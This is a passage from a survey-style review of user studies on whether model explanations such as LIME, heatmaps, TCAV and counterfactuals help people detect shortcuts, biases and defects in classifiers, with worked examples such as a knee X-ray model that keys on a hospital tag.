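The study on improving a classifier is the most relevant to finding defects. In the original experiment, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to find problems in the training data, edit the data and retrain the classifier. The classifier improved most when the dashboard combined information about the data with information about the model. When 14 language models stood in for the participants, 12 produced rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8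 Opus did not, although both had matched the human order exactly in the teaching and advice studies. GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, matched it exactly in this one. So a more capable language model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person, and a model that matches people's rankings on one task may not match them on another.

Other researchers ask language models to rate explanations rather than use them. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. For four explanations, GPT-5.4's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with those of 48 people, across the 32 combinations of explanation and quality.

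Much of that agreement could arise if both people and the language model rated all the explanations high for clarity and low for actionability, and agreement of that kind would not help anyone choose between explanations. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but each is based on only four explanations. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with a deletion-type score for which higher was better. This is not surprising, because GPT-5.4 judged the explanations without being able to test the models behind them.

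Language models have done better at predicting whether an explanation helps at all. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models another language model's written explanations of its answers. Both groups predicted that model's answers to altered versions of the questions more accurately with the explanations than without them. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions and on the capability of the predicting language model.

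Simulated users may also be more accurate than real people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on designing behavioural experiments, cites earlier work in which simulated participants were unrealistically accurate, and another study in which different language models responded differently to the same description of a person. Kenny and colleagues had a similar problem in one text task, where the language models did so well without help that explanations could add little. For the teaching study, they replaced a well-known formula for blood alcohol with an invented one, in case the models had already learned it.

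The husky classifier that looks at snow is a well-known example of a shortcut, so a language model may recognise it from its training data. Even with a new shortcut, a simulated auditor would have to miss roughly what people miss in order to predict how well they would do. If it spotted the hospital tag with every kind of heatmap, all the heatmaps would get the same score, even if only one would have helped the engineer.

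## Do people who rely on a model sensibly also notice when it is defective?

Many experiments on explanations give people a task, show them a model's answer and record whether they use it, but never ask them about the model itself. Explanations that help people reject wrong answers might also help an auditor find out what is wrong with the model, but this needs separate evidence, because people can reject a wrong answer without knowing why the model gave it.

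### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires such as the Hoffman trust scale, while reliance is an action they measure by watching what people do with the AI's answers. A doctor in a hurry may follow a classifier she distrusts, and a doctor who generally trusts it may still overrule it in a particular case.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the terms "correct AI reliance" and "correct self-reliance" for the two things a user has to get right. As rates, they are

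correct AI reliance = correct answers accepted / correct answers given by the AI

correct self-reliance = wrong answers rejected / wrong answers given by the AI.

A user who accepts every AI answer scores 100% on accepting correct answers and 0% on rejecting wrong ones. Some researchers don't measure either rate and only check whether a person is more accurate with the AI than without it. If the AI is usually right, a user who accepts every answer will pass that check.

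### Rejecting wrong answers without finding the cause

Suppose a radiologist uses the knee classifier on 200 X-rays. The classifier answers "arthritis" whenever an X-ray has a hospital tag, and this gives the right diagnosis for 180 of them. It is wrong on the other 20 because 10 healthy knees have a tag and 10 arthritic knees don't. The radiologist examines every knee herself. She accepts 171 of the 180 correct answers (95%) and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones (80%). Her final diagnoses are right 93.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the classifier alone.

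These are good scores, and she could achieve them without noticing the tag. She rejected 16 wrong answers because the knee didn't look the way the classifier's answer implied, so she may think of them as unrelated mistakes. Suppose the classifier is then used at a hospital where tags have nothing to do with the diagnosis, and it is wrong on 100 of 200 X-rays. If her two rates stay the same, she will accept 20 wrong answers instead of 4, and her accuracy will fall to 87.5%.

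A person can also notice a defect without knowing when to rely on the model. An engineer who can't read X-rays might discover that the classifier follows the tag and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

To diagnose the classifier, the radiologist would have to keep a record of its answers and look at them together. She would see the pattern only if she sorted all 200 X-rays by the classifier's answer and noticed that every X-ray it called "arthritis" has a tag and none it called "healthy" does. The errors alone wouldn't show this, because half of them have a tag and half don't. She would then have to cover some tags and run the classifier again, in case it was using something else that goes with the tag. She would also have to recognise this as a defect and report it. The reliance rates don't measure any of these steps, because they score each answer separately.

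### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both how well people understood a model and whether they noticed its large mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The simpler version of the model was

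price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw this two-feature version, and others saw a version that used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers had adjusted the two versions so that their rounded predictions agreed on almost every apartment in the experiment. Within each group, some participants saw the model's numbers (a "clear" model) and some saw only its predictions (a "black box"). Another group had no model.

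In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, with feedback, and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves. The table shows average results from the 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* for the first ten new apartments, which were ordinary.

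| Presentation | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in estimating the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
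| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People with the clear two-feature model were significantly better than the others at guessing its predictions. They were also more confident in those predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the model's predictions significantly more closely. On these ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

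The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced both because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. Participants who noticed the mistake could give a much lower estimate.

Participants with clear models stayed significantly closer to the model's wrong price than those with black boxes. The other apartment was real and less unusual, with two bathrooms. How far people moved from the model's price for that apartment did not differ significantly between presentations. People who had no model estimated the apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

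A second experiment used 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. People with the clear two-feature model were again best at guessing its predictions, and people with clear models again corrected the invented apartment's price less.

Across the four presentations, better understanding of the model did not consistently go with noticing fewer of its mistakes. Both clear models made people worse at noticing mistakes, but people with the clear eight-feature model were also the worst at guessing its predictions. The pattern did appear with the two-feature model. Seeing its numbers reduced people's average error in guessing its predictions from $206,000 to $132,000, but a later experiment that used only this model found that seeing the numbers made people correct its mistakes less. A developer who chose between these two presentations by forward simulation would have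 picked the one that was worse for catching large mistakes. These are comparisons between presentations, so they don't show whether the individuals who predicted the model best were also the ones who missed its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two reasons why clear models had done harm. The model's numbers may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Participants had also guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate, so those who guessed well may have been influenced by having a number close to the wrong price in front of them. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and clear models did no measurable harm, which fits both explanations.

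The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model priced the invented apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. Distraction by the numbers can therefore explain the difference, which appeared even without the guessing step. The researchers suggest training a second model to warn users about unusual cases. Such a warning could direct an auditor to odd inputs, but it would not help with a hospital tag that appears on ordinary X-rays.

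The overpricing had a single cause, the $350,000 the model added per bathroom, which participants with clear models could see on the screen. The researchers had used that number to design the strange apartments. It may have helped them and not the participants because they were looking for ways to make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price apartments. A lower estimate also doesn't show that a participant had found the cause. As the 2021 version cautions, people can correct a mistake without understanding why the model made it.

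### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately used a defective model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

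MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that clinicians saw the first two of the nine cases without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they were systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

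Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have recovered none of the loss or nearly two-thirds of it.

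The explanations did contain evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may have had trouble interpreting this, because highlighting a bone doesn't show that the model is responding to its density, or that density is a sign of age. Clinicians also had little chance to spot a pattern, since they saw only three biased cases, mixed with three standard ones.

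Diagnostic accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether clinicians noticed the bias. A clinician who noticed it and ignored the model would still have had to diagnose the patient alone, and clinicians working alone were wrong 27% of the time. Another might have rejected a biased prediction because it didn't fit the patient's symptoms, without suspecting more than a single mistake. So the trial is good evidence that these explanations did not reliably protect patients from a defective model, but weaker evidence of how many clinicians recognised the defect.

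### Trials in which explanations helped

More recent work has found benefits from explanations, but mostly in accepting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a trial in which plain-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. Participants accepted 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without, a significant improvement. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant.

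The overall gain depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right three times in four, these changes in behaviour lead to about 3 more appropriate decisions per 100, but if it is right only once in four, they lead to about 0.5 fewer. In a trial with a mostly accurate AI, greater willingness to accept advice can therefore count as better reliance.

Signal detection analysis gives a similar result. If a wrong answer is the signal and rejecting it is a hit, d′ was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them. Both values are low, and the difference could easily be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against treating the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

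*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a benefit, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Any explanation that persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have improved their accuracy. The experiment could not measure correct self-reliance, because participants had no wrong advice to reject.

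Explanations may also add little when the AI's answer alone helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Adding the heatmap did not significantly improve accuracy. The study was one of only eight in the review, 15.7% of the total, rated as having a low risk of bias.

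In a 2026 study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for the AI's recommended dose in ten cases, without telling the doctors. They left the model unchanged, so this tests whether a bad explanation influences doctors, not whether they notice a bad model. In these clinical studies, only Jabbour and colleagues planted a recurring defect in the model's predictions.

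### Judging the model as a whole

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked people to judge a whole model rather than its individual answers. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Before building it, the researchers showed 47 law students the 37 features in their data and asked which ones the model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often wanted to leave out race and gender. They most wanted to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

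The researchers then built a classifier out of if-then rules that used race and gender instead of the two features the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations, each a different set of rules that gave almost the same outputs as the classifier. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

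| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with history only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity is Lakkaraju and Bastani's term for an automatic score, the share of cases in which the explanation's rules and the classifier give the same output. The three explanations had almost the same fidelity, but most students rejected the model after seeing one of them and accepted it after seeing either of the other two.

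When features are correlated, an explanation can have high fidelity and still leave out the defect. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always have the same value. If the classifier uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the permitted one, the explanation matches the classifier on every case, so its fidelity is perfect. On the radiologist's X-rays, a rule that diagnosed every knee correctly without using the tag would have a fidelity of 90%.

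The researchers designed the explanations to mislead, so their results show that people can miss a defect even when an explanation has high fidelity, but not how often this happens with ordinary explanations. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, though the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to attribute to chance. Everyone judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment can't measure false alarms.

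Six other students from the original group could explore explanations interactively, for example by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one would have trusted the classifier. This suggests that people can avoid being misled by a summary if they can ask their own questions, but these students already knew which questions to ask.

Law students who saw race and gender in the rules nearly always rejected the model, but explanations that highlighted bone density did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. The law students read rules in words instead of interpreting an image, and they judged the model instead of a patient. They had also already said which features the model should not use. Any of these differences could explain why they did better. The knee engineer could ask for rules in words and judge the whole model, but she probably wouldn't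 think to list a hospital tag as a forbidden feature.

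## Can people find an unknown shortcut with the help of explanations?

Explanations would help an auditor most if they revealed shortcuts she had not thought of. The best-known evidence that they can do this comes from an experiment with a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies.

### Wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested whether people could use it to find a defect. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

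The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight of them, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

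| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, but the experiment had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement could have come from the second look. The experiment also didn't include a classifier free of shortcuts, so it could not measure false alarms. The two errors were strong clues, which may be why 12 students mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. The knee engineer may see very few errors like these. Colin and colleagues later reused the task to measure how well people predict a classifier's outputs.

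The researchers had also chosen the ten photographs, whereas an auditor has to decide for herself which predictions to inspect. Ribeiro and colleagues propose an algorithm to help her. It first calculates the importance of each feature j across all inputs:

importance of j = √(sum over all inputs i of |wᵢⱼ|),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that the explanation of input i gives to feature j. It then picks a small number of inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features, counting each feature only once. If LIME gave the hospital tag a large weight on many X-rays, the algorithm would probably pick at least one of them. But it would have to recognise the tag as the same feature on every X-ray. This is easy with words and hard with sections of images, and Ribeiro and colleagues left images to future work.

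They tested the algorithm on two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One relied heavily on clues such as message headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of test texts from the same source as its training data but only 57.3% of texts from other websites. They trained the other classifier on data with many of those clues removed, and it scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Members of the public saw both classifiers' explanations side by side and were good at picking the one that would work better in the real world. They did better still when the algorithm had chosen which texts to show them explanations for. However, they knew that one classifier was worse and could compare it with a better one, two advantages that the knee engineer lacks.

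### Shortcuts and other bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested heatmaps on the four kinds of bug shown in the table. They classified bugs by whether the source was the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs the model received after training. They examined heatmaps from up to 15 methods and also ran a study with 54 people, using similar bugs in a dog-breed classifier.

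| Source | Bug | What happened to the heatmaps | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Each class always has the same background | They marked the background | Doubted the model but did not clearly reject it |
| Training data | Wrong labels | They barely changed | Rejected the model because its answers were wrong |
| Model | Some parameters reset to random values | With some methods, they barely changed | Rejected the model because its answers were wrong |
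| Later inputs | Images unlike the training data | In some cases, they looked much as usual | Rejected the model because its answers were wrong |

Participants played quality testers at a company that sold animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale.

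The model with a shortcut was trained on photographs in which each dog breed had its own background, such as an empty room for boxers and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw dogs on those same backgrounds, so the model's answers were presumably mostly right and gave them little reason for suspicion. The longer version of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* gives participants' average ratings. The last column is an automatic score of how closely each method's heatmaps matched an ideal heatmap that marked only the background. That score comes from a separate model that told birds from dogs by their backgrounds.

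| Heatmap method | Rating of sound model | Rating of model with shortcut | Match with ideal heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | 0.70 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the defective model more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, which had the best automatic score of the three methods, they rated the defective model slightly higher than the sound one. A developer who relied on that score would have chosen the worst of the three for detecting the shortcut. This is weak evidence that higher scores go with worse detection, because it compares only three methods, their scores were close together, and the scores came from a different model. But it is one of the few cases in which the same researchers measured both an automatic score and people's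 judgements of a model with a shortcut.

The automatic score also depended heavily on which heatmap was treated as ideal. The researchers made a second ideal heatmap by weighting the first by the method's own heatmap of the background without an animal. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, scored 0.08 against the first ideal, the second-lowest of the 15 methods, and 0.98 against the second, the highest.

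All participants had heatmaps, so the study can't measure how much heatmaps helped compared with having none. But the kind of heatmap affected people's judgements, because their ratings of the model with the shortcut differed significantly between Integrated Gradients and each of the other two methods.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) concludes that participants relied mainly on the model's answers. They did so for the three bugs that made the answers wrong, but for the shortcut, most participants gave an unexpected heatmap as their reason. In a review published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer points out that participants could apparently choose only one reason. Someone who noticed both a wrong answer and a strange heatmap would probably have cited the answer, because it was more obvious. The reviewer suggests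 testing people only on correct predictions, which would be closer to the knee engineer's situation.

### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues ran the study that began with the knee engineer. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. To plant a shortcut, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. Tags can also cause shortcuts without anyone planting them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photograph.

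A model may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers checked each one with a spurious score. If j is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

probability that the model answers j after the signal is added, given that it did not answer j before.

Suppose the knee model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to grades other than the tagged one, and 180 of them switch to the tagged grade when someone pastes on a tag. The spurious score is then 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as defective if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

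They then compared heatmaps from defective and sound models. The similarity measure they used, SSIM, is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. They call values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | What a high value means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal detection | Defective model, image with the signal | Ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | The heatmap shows the signal to someone who includes it in the test |
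| Cause for concern | Defective model, image without the signal | Sound model, same image | The heatmap gives no hint of the defect |
| False alarm | Sound model, image with the signal | Defective model, same image | The sound model looks defective |
| False alarm against the ideal | Sound model, image with the signal | Ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | The heatmap marks a signal that the model ignores |

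These are SmoothGrad's results:

| Measure | Hands, tag | Knees, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Knees, blur | Dogs, blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal detection | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 | – | – | – |

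For dog breeds with a tag, the defective model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal, compared with 0.73 for the sound model, which ignored the tag. The difference is within the margin of error, so someone who saw the tag highlighted would learn very little about whether the model used it. For the knee X-rays, the similarity was 0.49 for the defective model and 0.48 for the sound one. With Gradient heatmaps of dogs, the sound model had the higher similarity, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the defective model.

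In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation was best at detecting known tags but also had the highest false-alarm values. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges heatmaps only by how well they mark a known defect. The blur was harder for every method, and no heatmaps of defective models scored above 0.35 against the ideal. A blurred background has no obvious mark for a heatmap to highlight.

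The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. But by their scale, SmoothGrad's values of 0.33 to 0.41 mean the two models' heatmaps looked quite different on images without tags. The difference may not help an auditor, because she usually has no sound version of the model to compare with, and two sound models might also produce different heatmaps.

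The other kinds of explanation also depended on the user's choices. TCAV, which computes concept scores, could detect a tag or stripes if the user tested for them. If she tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would check, such as the finger joints and wrist, the defective model looked like a sound one. Another program proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it separated out the tag in only 25% of the examples tested. Ranked training examples revealed the tag only if the user asked about an image with a tag and then noticed that the top-ranked images also had tags.

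### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a user study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told one group that models might rely on spurious signals. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The table shows the median ratings.

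| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: defective model | Told: sound model | Told: defective model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective when participants had not been told about spurious signals, and that only TCAV was effective when they had been told. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites this finding in its summary of the case against post-hoc explanations.

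The table supports a weaker conclusion. People who had not been told about the shortcut gave both models a 4 when they saw no explanation. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they gave the sound model a 4 and the defective one a 3, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. But they did not reject the defective model, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale. It is unclear whether a hospital would investigate further if its engineer were undecided.

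Ranked training examples also lowered the median from 4 to 3 for the defective model, but they did the same for the sound model. The participants who saw these examples seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the models apart. In a study with only defective models, ranked examples would have looked as useful as SmoothGrad.

The warning may have had a similar effect on people who used TCAV. It lowered the median ratings of both models by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The defective model's median fell to 2, which Adebayo and colleagues count as a rejection, but people also became less willing to recommend the sound model. In signal detection terms, the warning may have changed their criterion but not their sensitivity.

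Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. In a group of 25, one changed answer can move the median from 4 to 3. The medians also don't show how many people in each group would have rejected each model, so they can't provide hit rates or false-alarm rates.

Recommendations also don't reliably show whether someone has found a defect. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) mentions that people in its pilot studies considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Someone who gave the defective classifier a 3 or 4 may therefore have found the shortcut and thought it acceptable, while someone who gave it a 2 may have disliked it for another reason. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking how the classifier worked.

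Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, is more favourable about both of Adebayo's experiments than Adebayo and colleagues were. Müller counts them as evidence that heatmaps help, because people recommended the biased models less, though she notes that people did not fully reject those models. Across the review, the evidence of a benefit was most consistent for detecting bugs and biases. But that evidence includes the wolf experiment and Colin and colleagues' version of it, in which every participant judged a biased classifier. Only three of the 68 studies asked people to report whether a model relied on an artefact in the data, and only two asked whether they would recommend the model.

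Müller also describes interviews in which professional developers said that heatmaps helped them form and test hypotheses about a model. Some stopped looking for bugs once a few examples seemed to reveal a problem. Developers who find one shortcut through an explanation could therefore miss another.

### Finding biases without an explanation

Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with simply looking at many of the model's outputs together. They invented two kinds of animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the type of animal, and the classifier learned to use both. The background and the animals' posture were unrelated to the type. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

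One group saw 50 images sorted into five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. Another group saw counterfactuals, in which a program gradually altered an image to change the classifier's answer. A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had discovered, with the corresponding parts of images highlighted. The study recruited 240 people, and the researchers accepted responses from 192 of them. The table shows the percentage of answers from those 192 that were right.

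| Attribute | Used by the classifier? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not significant. Counterfactuals helped significantly more people find the colour bias, but they also led significantly more people to suspect the background. The program that altered the images had also changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered.

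The hit rate for the two biases, colour and shape, averaged 76% with sorted images and 86% with counterfactuals. The false-alarm rate for the two irrelevant attributes averaged 17% with sorted images and 25% with counterfactuals. These rates give a d′, the signal-detection measure of how well people tell relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, of about 1.7 for sorted images and 1.8 for counterfactuals. Most of the gain in hits may therefore have come from people being more willing to call an attribute relevant.

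People who saw concepts were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to light up completely and on its own. When the whole animal lit up, they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered.

Participants also reasoned differently about exceptions. Some decided that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both types, and most of these participants missed the colour bias. Others noticed that Peekies were more likely to be blue and accepted that there would be exceptions. The knee engineer would face the same difficulty if the tag usually, but not always, determined the classifier's prediction.

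Finding an unknown shortcut is harder in one respect than the task Sixt and colleagues set, because they gave participants a list of attributes to consider, so nobody had to think of colour unprompted. Their experiment therefore falls between a test for a known shortcut and a search for an unknown one. Even so, neither explanation was clearly better than sorting the images by the classifier's output. Anyone can do that without explanation software, so a study that compares explanations only with unsorted images may overstate how much they add.

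### Information that people may miss

People may miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it or because they don't recognise the sign. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much information explanations contain about a shortcut, using a method that resembles a SimEval.

1. They plant a square, a stripe or random noise in the training images of one class.
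2. They train 100 models that rely on the planted signal and 100 that do not.
3. They generate explanations from 70 models of each kind and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
4. They test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% means that it did no better than guessing.

They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients.

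| Planted signal | dSprites: heatmaps | dSprites: influential examples | dSprites: concepts | 3dshapes: heatmaps | 3dshapes: influential examples | 3dshapes: concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 80% | 89% | 72% | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% | 99% | 70% | 57% |

Every score was above 50%, so all three kinds of explanation contained some information about whether the model relied on the signal. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a defective model from its heatmaps almost every time, even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use. Influential examples scored highest on dSprites, while heatmaps scored highest on 3dshapes.

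Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Cardozo's team created artificial heatmaps that were either ideal or pure noise. On known signal detection, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97, although the noise contained no information about the model. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images were almost completely dissimilar, so the meaning of a similarity score evidently depends on the images. The classifier's accuracy differed more between the two kinds of heatmap, at about 82% with the ideal ones and 51% with noise.

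The paper suggests in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations", but its experiments had no human participants. The classifier also learned from labelled explanations of models with the same planted signal, so, like the algorithm in the data-bug task, it was checking for a known problem.

It is also unclear what the classifier detected. The researchers had adjusted the defective models' training to make them rely on the planted signal as strongly as possible, and the classifier may have detected some other trace of this training instead of the signal. Even if it did detect the signal, people might miss it, as they often missed the bug in the data-bug task.

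### Later work

No one appears to have directly replicated Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study with human participants. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to build better tools or tested people on related tasks.

Some of these tools address the problem that a heatmap can't mark a signal that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier for sheep and cows that relied on a red patch added to the training images. When it mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, the Grad-CAM heatmap couldn't show why. The paper's method found the training image that most influenced the mistake and marked the patch in it. A tool like this might help the knee engineer even if she happened to pick only X-rays without tags.

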